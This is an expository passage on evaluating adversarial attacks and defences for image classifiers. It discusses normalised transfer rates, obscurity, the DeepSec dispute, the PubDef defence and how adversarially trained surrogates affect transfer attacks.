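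The ratio depends as much on the white-box attack as on transfer. With the same surrogate, target and budget, OPS fooled ViT-B on 13.8% of images, almost the same share as PGD. But its white-box success on ViT-B was only 17.4%, so its normalised rate is 13.8/17.4 = 0.79. This rate is higher than PGD's because OPS is worse at attacking ViT-B directly, not because it transfers much better. We know from PGD that at least 42.0% of the images are vulnerable at this budget, and dividing by that figure instead gives OPS a rate of 0.33. Using the strongest available white-box attack as the denominator for every transfer attack would avoid the problem.

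Small denominators also make the ratio unstable. Two other attacks, FAP and P2FA, each transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one on 0.6% of images (3 out of 500). FAP's white-box success rate on the adversarially trained network was 30.0% and P2FA's was 2.0%, so their normalised rates are 0.02 and 0.30, although both fooled the target on the same number of images. One more successful transfer would raise P2FA's ratio to 0.40. If the white-box attack never succeeds, the ratio is undefined, and if it succeeds less often than the transfer attack, the ratio exceeds 1.

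Dividing a transfer attack's success rate by the white-box success rate rarely changes it much for an undefended target, because a good white-box attack fools the model on nearly every image. This normalised rate matters mainly in comparisons with robust models, where errors on clean images can distort it badly. Suppose a model gets 40% of clean images wrong, a white-box attack raises this to 80%, and a transfer attack has no effect. If both success rates count every error, the normalised rate is 0.5, even though the transfer attack caused none of the errors. A paper should report both original success rates and the number of images alongside the normalised rate.

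### Success rates in medical imaging

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a success rate can be without these controls. The study tested seven undefended networks on four collections of medical images: tissue samples, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. It combined seven attacks, five budgets and every pairing of surrogate and target within the convolutional and transformer families, including white-box attacks, for a total of 3,500 configurations.

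Raising the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 hardly changed the average success rates:

| Networks | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.1% to 94.1% | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5% to 100% | 91.4% to 92.8% |

Across all configurations, the correlation between success and the ℓ₂ size of the change was only 0.03. The correlation with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, was −0.11. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and distortion measure different things, and that a thorough evaluation needs to report both. They are right that a success rate alone cannot distinguish a nearly invisible attack from an obvious one that a radiologist might notice.

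Their further claim, that a larger budget gives an attacker almost no advantage, is much less secure. The researchers used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images. Their success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, and they do not report accuracy on clean images. A network trained to recognise everyday objects may identify tissue types little better than chance, and a random guess among the nine types in one of the collections is wrong 89% of the time. If the networks were already wrong on most images, a larger budget could not raise the success rate much.

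Other results in the study fit this explanation. Six of the seven attacks, ranging from single-step FGSM to variance tuning, had almost the same average transfer success, between 80.5% and 81.4%. Such attacks differ widely on ordinary photographs. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, for example, variance tuning fooled VGG-16 almost twice as often as I-FGSM. Transfer attacks on the chest X-rays had an average success rate of 100% against the vision transformers, and that average includes budgets as low as 2/255. It seems more likely that these networks got almost every X-ray wrong before any attack than that every attack transferred perfectly.

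The attacks had some effect, since white-box success on the convolutional networks was at least 14 points higher than transfer success. Without the clean accuracy of each network on each collection, we cannot tell how many of the remaining errors the attacks caused.

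## What does it prove when a defence survives attacks made on an undefended model?

By itself, surviving these attacks proves only that the defended model classifies those particular images correctly. Many teams have concluded from such results that their model was robust, and stronger attacks have often proved them wrong. But some real attackers may only be able to reuse images made to fool another model, and the test is a useful measure of how well the defence works against them.

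### The missing premise

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack built on an undefended model makes that model misclassify most images.
2. The defended model classifies the same altered images correctly.
3. Therefore, the defended model is robust at this budget.

The attack's success on the undefended model shows that the attack code works. But concluding that the defended model is robust also requires the two models to share their weaknesses. Otherwise, the defended model could have many adversarial examples that an attack on the undefended model would never find. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would detect adversarial examples if the defended model had any.

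The earlier linear example shows how easily a defence can survive transferred attacks without being robust. A white-box attack lowered the target's margin by about 0.96, but a transferred attack lowered it by only 0.19, because the two models' weights had the same sign on 60% of the inputs. A target with a margin of 0.5 would therefore survive the transferred attack but not the white-box one. If a defence reduced the agreement from 60% to 50%, the transferred attack would not lower the margin, while the white-box attack would be as strong as before.

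We cannot tell from the test result whether the defended and undefended models share weaknesses. If the attack fails on the defended model, the defence may have removed the weaknesses or only moved them, and the accuracy is the same in both cases.

How much we learn from a pass depends on how often vulnerable defences pass. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed defences are robust and all of these pass, but so do 60% of the other 90. Then 64 defences pass, and only 10, or 16%, are robust. If a harder test still passes every robust defence but only 5% of the vulnerable ones, 69% of all defences that pass are robust. These shares are invented, but the first case fairly represents a test that most vulnerable defences can pass.

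A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one, because a defended model that misclassifies the transferred images is vulnerable to them. Carlini and colleagues therefore call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues express the problem as a gap between two risks. The adversarial risk is the average loss when every image x undergoes the worst permitted change:

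L(θ) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the classifier with parameters θ, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. In practice, a researcher runs a particular attack A and measures the average loss on the images it produces:

L̂(θ, A) = E[ ℓ(f(A(x)), y) ]

The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference:

obscurity = L(θ) − L̂(θ, A)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates, and obscurity is the accuracy under the attack minus the worst-case accuracy. A model that scores 75% under a transferred attack and 0% in the worst case has an obscurity of 75 percentage points to that attack, but its obscurity to a better attack could be zero.

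Calculating the worst case exactly is usually infeasible, because it would mean searching every permitted change to every image. But a stronger attack gives a minimum for the obscurity. If it lowers accuracy from 75% to 20%, the obscurity to the original attack is at least 55 points.

The error from using a weak attack always makes the defence look more robust than it is, whereas an estimate of clean accuracy from a random sample of images may be too high or too low.

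### Results from 2018

Uesato and colleagues re-tested several defences whose original evaluations had relied on transferred images. For JPEG compression, PixelDefend and the High-level Guided Denoiser (HGD), the surrogate was the undefended classifier. For a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture, it was a combination of 21 fixed versions of the defended model. The left column of accuracies comes from their own replication of the original tests:

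| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy under the transferred attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| HGD | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable a picture is. Before classification, it adjusts the pixels, by up to 16 steps each in this test, to make the picture more probable. This adjustment is a long calculation, and the gradient shrinks almost to nothing as it passes back through the steps. Uesato and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from the model's outputs, as a query-based attacker would. They used a faster version of PixelDefend than the original and warn that the exact figures may differ as a result, but that change can't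 explain a fall of more than 65 points in accuracy.

The PixelCNN was also tested as a detector that rejects improbable pictures. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored the detector. When the attacker also tried to make each picture more probable, the detector caught none.

Adversarial training held up better. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 47% under PGD and 51% under the attack with estimated gradients. The second attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues consider this far from conclusive, but nobody had found stronger attacks on this defence like those that ruined the others. Adversarial training attacks the network's current parameters throughout, so the attacks target the network's own weaknesses instead of another model's.

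### Why the denoiser resisted transferred images

HGD cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It is trained to make the classifier's raw scores for the cleaned image match those for the unaltered one. It won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, where it performed well against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced.

Liao and colleagues, who created the denoiser, had also run what they called a white-box test, but the attacker had only the gradients of the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran ordinary PGD on it, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The combined network's gradients had been usable all along, so this was not a case of gradient masking.

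A toy example shows how a model can resist every transferred image and still have no robust accuracy. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are both +0.02 in every picture of a dog and −0.02 in every picture of a cat. The undefended classifier uses only a, and answers "dog" if it is positive. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, an attacker can lower a to −0.01 in a picture of a dog and change the answer to "cat". The gradient with respect to b is zero, so the attack does not change b.

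A denoiser trained on such attacks can learn to replace a with a copy of b. This restores a to +0.02, and the defended model gets every transferred picture right. But if the attacker also computes the gradient through the denoiser, only b has a nonzero slope. The attacker lowers b to −0.01, and the denoiser copies that value into a. The defended model's accuracy is 100% under the transferred attack and 0% in the worst case.

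HGD is far more complicated than this, but it could resist transferred images in the same way, by making the final answer depend on different combinations of pixels. A denoiser may also add weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues mention a 2014 MNIST experiment in which Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, in front of a classifier. The combination resisted attackers who did not know about the autoencoder, but was more vulnerable to a white-box attack than the classifier alone.

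None of this makes the contest result false. Uesato and colleagues describe HGD as progress against attackers without access to the model. But in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the transfer attack L2T fooled HGD on most images, though with a larger budget (16/255 instead of 2/255). Even a claim limited to transfer attacks therefore depends on the budget and on the attacks available at the time.

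### The DeepSec dispute

A year later, researchers still disagreed about what such tests could show. Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They created adversarial examples on an undefended model, tested them on many defended ones, and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

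Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected that most of these defences had no robustness against the best attacks then known. The main complaint was that DeepSec had evaluated the defences obliviously, with attacks that took no account of them. Carlini accepted that testing whether attacks transfer from undefended to defended models might be of some interest, but wanted DeepSec to restrict all its conclusions to attackers who rely on transfer, send no queries and do not adapt.

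The argument began on DeepSec's code page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). Computers store the bytes of a number with the least significant byte either first or last. Carlini compared the defences there to a new machine that put this byte in the middle. The machine would be immune to all existing malware, but only until someone rewrote the malware for it.

The DeepSec team made three points in reply:

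- The paper had stated its assumption near the beginning, that the attacker has full knowledge of the target model but is unaware of any defences.
- An adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and nobody can prove that a given one is the best.
- Users who wanted to attack the defended models directly could do so with most of them, by loading the defended model's file in place of the original.

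Being unable to prove that an adaptive attack is the best possible does not justify leaving it out. Even a mediocre one can lower the estimate of a defence's accuracy, and researchers can keep the transferred attack's result wherever that is lower. The stated assumption is also less clear than the team suggested. An attacker who knows everything about the undefended model and nothing about the defence has white-box access only to the surrogate, so the attack on the defended model is a transfer attack.

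Carlini answered that the paper should then say so in its abstract, introduction and conclusion, and wherever it made general claims. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

Several other problems made DeepSec's comparison hard to trust even as a study of transfer. Its implementation of FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on MNIST, while Carlini's succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. DeepSec also ranked defences by average accuracy over many attacks, although a real attacker would pick the attack that works best.

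DeepSec tested defences only on images that had fooled the undefended model, which also distorted the comparison between attacks. LLC, a single-step attack, fooled the undefended model on just 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled an adversarially trained network. ILLC, the iterated version, fooled the undefended model on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those also fooled the adversarially trained network. LLC therefore looks more than twice as effective, even though it fooled the adversarially trained network on only about 52 images and ILLC fooled it on 163.

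### When transfer is the realistic threat

Carlini's objection defeats a claim of general robustness, but not every defence needs to withstand every attacker. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a spam filter whose model the attacker cannot access needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, where the aim is to find the worst case. They also argue that an attack does not count as breaking a defence if it falls outside the defence's stated threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

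Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, build their defence around a limited threat model of this kind, which they call transfer attack with public source models:

- The attacker can download any public model trained for the same task and use its gradients.
- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network, for lack of data, expertise or money.
- The attacker can submit one or more altered inputs to the target, but cannot use a long series of queries to improve them.

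*Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023) considers tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker at once. Keeping a model's parameters secret and limiting queries do not stop someone from submitting an image made on a downloaded model. The paper acknowledges that this attacker is weaker than the usual ones, but predicts that such attacks will be the most common because they require the fewest resources.

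Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and chooses the best available combination of public model and attack method. In the oblivious tests of HGD and in DeepSec, the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, since a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. The attacker in Sitawarin and colleagues' work lacks resources rather than information, which is a more plausible restriction, but it still has to hold in practice.

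### How PubDef works

PubDef trains a network on clean images together with attacks made on public models. In its simplest form, with one attack, the training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E[ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x_adv, y) ]

This resembles adversarial training, but the altered image x_adv comes from a public model and does not change as θ changes, so the team can generate the attacks once, before training begins. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that, for 50 passes through the data, this method takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

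They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender tries to prepare for every combination. In a small version with four public models and PGD, the defender had four networks, each trained against attacks from one of the public models, and chose among them at random. When both sides played optimally, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained against all four scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on which public model the attacker used.

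Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues group the models by training method. On CIFAR-10, they take one model from each of four groups: ordinary networks, networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes, networks adversarially trained against ℓ₂ changes, and networks trained to cope with noise, blur and similar corruption. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they leave out the ℓ₂ group because few such models are available.

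PubDef's robustness depends heavily on which groups its training models come from. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ₂ model lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it by 31.7 points. Adding more models from the same groups, up to all 24 in the study, raised that accuracy by only about 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. A new kind of public model might therefore threaten PubDef more than many more models of the existing kinds.

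### PubDef's accuracy

The evaluation combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 transfer attacks on each collection of images. Each cell gives the clean accuracy first and the accuracy under the most successful attack second, in percent. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust ones of the same architecture on RobustBench, a public ranking based on white-box attacks:

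| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

PubDef is more accurate than adversarial training on all three datasets, both on clean inputs and under attack, so within this threat model it is the better choice however common attacks are. Compared with an undefended model, it loses 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, but 5.3 on CIFAR-100.

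The undefended accuracies of exactly 0.0% are surprisingly low for transfer attacks. If the undefended network was also one of the 24 public models, the strongest attack on it would be a white-box attack, which would easily explain the 0.0%. The gain over the undefended row would then be too large. The comparison with adversarial training does not depend on that row.

PubDef was trained only on PGD attacks from three or four public models, so most of the 264 attacks were not in its training. The strongest attack overall lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the strongest attack used in training on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points more on CIFAR-100, but by 7.6 points more on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable attacks lie in relatively few directions, which would fit the overlapping subspaces that Tramèr and colleagues found. If so, a network that learns to resist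 a few of these attacks would also resist many others.

The score uses the one attack that does best on average, so it is not quite the worst case even for these 264 attacks. Different attacks may fool the model on different images, and the threat model allows the attacker to submit more than one attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as wrong if any attack succeeds on it, which could lower PubDef's figures but not raise them.

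Stronger transfer attacks may also exist. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked four public models at once, but the best of these ensemble attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did less damage than the best single-model attack. They leave more sophisticated ensembles to later work. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success against seven target networks, including Swin and ConvNeXt models, rises predictably with the number of surrogates. An attacker can download hundreds of surrogates, far more than the four used against PubDef, although this result does not show that a larger ensemble would defeat a network trained to resist such attacks.

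No independent team seems to have re-tested PubDef, so almost all the evidence for it comes from its creators, who do report where it fails.

### PubDef against stronger attackers

PGD with enough steps lowers PubDef's accuracy to 0% when it uses PubDef's own gradients. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's obscurity to the strongest public transfer attack is 88.6 points. Uesato and colleagues found the same kind of gap for HGD. The gap arises because PubDef trains on a fixed set of altered images made from other models, so training does not remove weaknesses that those models lack.

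Attackers who can send queries are also dangerous. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks with Square, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. They then repeated the test with an existing defence against queries, which adds random noise to each input. The accuracies are in percent:

| | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
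|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Undefended, with noise | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

With noise, PubDef does best under attack, but its clean accuracy falls by 7.2 points. A system can therefore keep PubDef's near-perfect clean accuracy only if it blocks queries in some other way. Halving the noise is a compromise, giving 92.6% clean accuracy and 75.6% accuracy after 1,000 queries.

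The assumption that attackers cannot train a network may be harder to defend. Sitawarin and colleagues admit that a determined attacker with enough money could collect images, label them by hand or with the target model, and train a private surrogate. Papernot and colleagues did something similar in 2016, starting from only 150 images of digits, though on a very simple task. An attacker who knows the defence could also apply it to the surrogate.

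*TransferBreaker* (2026) examines such attackers for speech recognisers that a company has fine-tuned from a public model. One attacker knew the defence and trained a surrogate on public speech recordings. Another also had the target's private training data, which raised the attack's measured strength by about 4.5 points in each of four comparisons. Even a surrogate with the same data, architecture and settings as the target did not make the attack match a white-box one. Keeping the parameters secret can therefore help even after almost everything else has leaked.

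Parameters are awkward to keep secret, however. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, like a good encryption key. The owner of a stolen PubDef network can train another, but Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on the pixels transfer well between models that differ only in their random initialization. Adversarial examples made on the stolen network might well fool its replacement too.

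### Matching the test to the attacker

If a company puts its model in a phone app or a car, attackers can extract the parameters, so accuracy under transferred attacks is almost irrelevant. For an online service that answers thousands of queries from anyone, the defence must also withstand query-based attacks. Transfer tests are most relevant to a system that keeps its parameters secret and permits few attempts, as long as the attacker in the test knows the defence and uses the best public models and methods.

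A defence that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a weaker one at the same budget, but a white-box ranking of two defences may not hold for the weaker attacker. PubDef has 0% accuracy under white-box attack, yet its accuracy under the strongest public transfer attack is almost 20 points higher than that of the adversarially trained network.

The CIFAR-10 figures without noise give a rough idea of how much a defender must rely on the limits holding. Suppose a share q of attacks comes from people who can send 1,000 queries, and the rest are the strongest public transfer attack. The two defences' accuracies on attacked images are

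PubDef: 88.6 · (1 − q) + 8.8 · q

Adversarial training: 68.8 · (1 − q) + 67.3 · q

They are equal when about 25% of the attacks use queries. PubDef does better when fewer do, and its higher clean accuracy adds to the advantage.

But q is unlikely to stay fixed, because attackers can change their methods when the old ones fail. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, on Carlini's website, illustrates this with a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Changing the shift to 14 stops an attacker who is using the old number, but only until they try 14. If attackers can get around the query limit as easily, for example by opening more accounts, they will do so once public transfer attacks stop working, and adversarial training becomes the safer choice.

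## What changes when the attack is made on a defended model?

Attackers who suspect that a target is defended can build their adversarial images on a defended surrogate instead of an ordinary one. This takes little extra effort, because anyone can download dozens of adversarially trained networks. Using a defended surrogate makes transfer attacks on defended targets considerably more damaging, although good adversarially trained classifiers still resist most of them. Against undefended targets, defended surrogates are much worse than ordinary ones in some experiments and better in others.

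### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux and colleagues compared the two kinds of surrogate using nine attacks and 181 models. Eighteen models served as surrogates. The other 163 were targets: 12 undefended and 66 defended networks for CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended ones for ImageNet. They ranked the defended networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong white-box attacks, and chose the worst, the median and the best as defended surrogates. These are the error rates in percent, averaged over the nine attacks, at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet:

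| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98 | 12.28 | 24.22 | 28.34 |
| Undefended | 77.41 | 14.82 | 57.43 | 30.04 |
| Defended (median) | 26.83 | 21.28 | 32.38 | 32.56 |

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. Undefended surrogates raise the error of defended CIFAR-10 networks only from 12.28% to 14.82%, while the median defended surrogate raises it to 21.28%. Against undefended networks, undefended surrogates are more effective, producing 77.41% error compared with 26.83% for the defended surrogate.

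The 26.83% average overstates how well attacks usually transfer from defended surrogates, because one of the nine attacks, LGV, raises it. LGV first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues think may undo its robustness. LGV caused an error rate of 91.89% in the undefended CIFAR-10 networks when it started from the median defended surrogate, while the other eight attacks averaged 18.7%.

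The robustness of the defended surrogate seems to matter much less. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten more CIFAR-10 surrogates, one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended networks. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results show that an attacker does not need to find the most robust model available.

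The defended and undefended surrogates in this study also had different architectures, which could explain some of the gap. *RobustBlack* largely avoids this problem by comparing an ordinary and a robust version of the same network, WideResNet-101-2, on ImageNet at 4/255. The average success rate of ordinary surrogates was 35.19 percentage points higher than that of robust surrogates against an ordinary ResNet-50, but 6.42 points lower against robust targets. GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections, fooled a highly robust Swin-L transformer on 0.53% of images with the ordinary surrogate and on 8.16% with the robust one. The averages include two attacks that combine several surrogates and query the target, so they do not measure transfer alone.

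A defence that includes an ordinary model can be vulnerable to ordinary surrogates. One defence in *RobustBlack* blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It was the second most robust of the nine defences under AutoAttack, but it did worse than plain adversarial training against seven attacks built on ordinary surrogates. The researchers suspect that these attacks exploit the ordinary network.

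### Total error and added error

The figures that Fenaux and colleagues call "accuracy degradation" are total error rates, not drops from clean accuracy, so they include images that the target got wrong before the attack. Subtracting the error rate without an attack gives the added error. For defended CIFAR-10 networks, the added error is 2.54 points with undefended surrogates and 9.00 points with the median defended surrogate. The added error is therefore 3.5 times as high with the defended surrogate, but the total error is only 1.4 times as high.

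The distinction is important for the paper's most striking claim, that testing only with undefended surrogates can underestimate transfer attacks by a factor of 3.73. This factor compares the best attack of each kind on defended CIFAR-10 networks:

- With an undefended surrogate, the best attack is OPS, which adds 4.61 points of error.
- With a defended surrogate, the best is VNI-FGSM, a combination of variance tuning and momentum, which adds 17.19 points.

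The stronger attack adds 17.19 percentage points of error and the weaker one adds 4.61, a ratio of 3.73. The total error rates are 29.47% and 16.89%, a ratio of only 1.74. Added error is the better measure of an attack's effect, so the larger ratio is fair if the reader knows what it means. But even under the stronger attack, the defended networks still classify 70.53% of images correctly.

The warning applies to the many benchmarks that build every attack on ordinary networks. But Carlini and colleagues had already suggested using adversarially trained surrogates in 2019, and the PubDef evaluation had included them.

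### The opposite result at 16/255

*Defense That Attacks* reports that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than those built on ordinary ones, to both defended and undefended targets. The researchers adversarially trained a version of each of 36 ImageNet architectures and used ordinary pretrained networks for comparison. They built attacks on four of the smaller architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients, which sum a network's gradients as the image brightens in steps from black to normal.

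The table shows the targets' average accuracy in percent. Each cell under attack covers 32 pairs of surrogate and target, with 2,000 images per pair:

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Ordinary surrogates lower the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by about 16 points, and adversarially trained surrogates lower it by about 51, which agrees with the result of Fenaux and colleagues. But adversarially trained surrogates also lower the accuracy of ordinary targets by 6.3 points more than ordinary surrogates do, the reverse of what Fenaux and colleagues found.

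Attacks made on the adversarially trained surrogate did more damage than those made on its ordinary counterpart in 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target. Four of the five exceptions involve closely related architectures, such as a small and a large DenseNet, so an ordinary surrogate can still be the better choice if it closely resembles the target.

To explain the results, the researchers mapped which pixels most influenced each network's answer. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the adversarially trained network would therefore damage features that almost any classifier uses. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that defended surrogates should do well against every target, so it cannot by itself explain why they fail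 against some.

### Why the studies disagree

The difference in budget is an obvious possible cause. Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 and 4/255, and *RobustBlack* used 4/255. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), recent transfer studies have moved to these smaller budgets because 16/255 has become relatively easy for strong attacks.

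Two results in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* seem to support this explanation. The PGD attack on a robust Swin-B, mentioned earlier, had an average success rate of 78.5% against four undefended networks at 16/255. At 4/255, PGD run on a robust ResNet-50 had a success rate of 5.6% against an ordinary ResNet-50. But the two attacks also used surrogates with different architectures, so we cannot tell whether the budget or the architecture caused the difference. A rate of 5.6% is also not low for PGD at this budget, since an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate averaged 2.8% against three undefended networks of other designs. The test therefore shows weak transfer at 4/255, but it does not show that an ordinary surrogate would have done better.

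Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, provide a cleaner comparison. They used the same surrogates at all three budgets on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows how often PGD succeeded, in percent, averaged over four ordinary targets:

| Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
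| 8/255 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 31.0 |
| 16/255 | 59.1 | 97.1 | 38.0 |

The adversarially trained surrogate's advantage grows with the budget, which fits the budget explanation. But adversarial training does not put the surrogate at a disadvantage even at 4/255, so something else must have contributed to the losses that Fenaux and colleagues and *RobustBlack* found.

The strength of the adversarial training is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with a range of budgets and found that transfer to ordinary networks first improved and then worsened as the training budget grew. The networks in *Defense That Attacks* were trained only mildly, at 2/255. Their ResNet-50 kept 13.2% accuracy against PGD at 4/255 using the network's own gradients. A RobustBench ResNet-50 tested in *RobustBlack* kept 35.0% at the same budget against AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. The "defended"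 surrogates in the two groups of studies may therefore have differed considerably in robustness.

### Smoothness and similarity

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects of adversarial training. It smooths the surrogate's loss, which helps attacks transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks, which hinders transfer.

They measure smoothness by the largest curvature σ of the loss around an image, with a lower σ meaning a smoother loss. Adversarial training tends to reduce σ. If the loss is at a minimum at the original image, its slope there is zero, and the worst change of size ε raises the loss by about

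½ · σ · ε²

Adversarial training penalises this increase, and more heavily for a larger ε. In their measurements, most of the improvement in smoothness came at small training budgets. At larger budgets, σ could fall only a little further, while the gradients kept diverging from those of the ordinary targets.

The same quantity, σ, helps explain why the attack budget matters. Moving an image a distance r changes the gradient by up to about σr. A large attack moves the image far enough for a rough surrogate's gradient to change completely, so the directions it follows may be useful only against that surrogate. With a smooth surrogate, the initial direction stays useful over a greater distance. If the attack budget is small, the gradient can't change much with either kind of surrogate, and agreement between the models at the starting point matters more.

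The correlations on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. For a ResNet-50 target, the correlation between attack success and the surrogate's smoothness rose from 0.54 at 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation between attack success and gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Both correlations moved in the same directions for the other three targets. This supports the explanation, although it does not prove that smoothness and similarity caused the differences in success.

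The advice to match the target's training works for adversarial training but not in general. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG-16 networks trained in various ways, each time comparing an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate with one trained in the same way as the target. These are the untargeted success rates in percent:

| Target's training | Ordinary surrogate | Matched surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, weaker | 51.33 | 76.96 |
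| Adversarial, stronger | 22.49 | 69.56 |
| Patches from other images pasted in | 79.49 | 54.57 |
| Parts of the image masked | 76.33 | 79.11 |
| Softened labels | 72.34 | 46.66 |
| Images blended together | 69.25 | 54.43 |

Matching tripled attack success against the network with stronger adversarial training, but lowered it by 15 to 26 points for three of the other four methods. The best surrogates in this experiment had no adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues produced them by penalising sharp changes in output when the input changes, and by seeking parameters whose training loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

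### Where defended models are sensitive

If defended models share weaknesses with each other, we might expect them to react to changes in the same parts of an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tests this with sensitivity maps. For a classifier, the map gives each colour value of each pixel one of three labels:

- +1 if raising the value increases the loss
- −1 if raising the value decreases the loss
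- 0 if the slope is no steeper than 0.00001 in either direction

The similarity of two maps is their cosine. For example, the maps (+1, 0, −1, +1) and (+1, 0, −1, −1) agree on two of the three values that are sensitive in both and disagree on one, so their cosine is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Averaged over 100 images, the similarity was close to zero for any pair that included an ordinary classifier, but positive for every pair of robust ones. The robust classifiers' maps concentrated on the objects in the images, while the ordinary classifiers' maps looked like noise. The normalised transfer rate was also higher between robust classifiers.

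Attacks can transfer between models even when the similarity between their maps is near zero. OPS transfers well between ordinary classifiers at 16/255, although their maps have almost nothing in common. The maps describe the slopes at the original image, so an attack that moves far from that image or averages over many altered copies can find weaknesses that are not visible in those slopes.

Purifiers need a different kind of map because some of them, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient. The researchers randomly moved every value in an image up or down by 16/255, repeated this five times, and looked at how the purifier's output changed. A location gets a 0 if its output barely changes. It gets a −1 if its output always moves in the same direction, even though the noise changed direction. All other locations get a +1, which means an attacker can still influence them.

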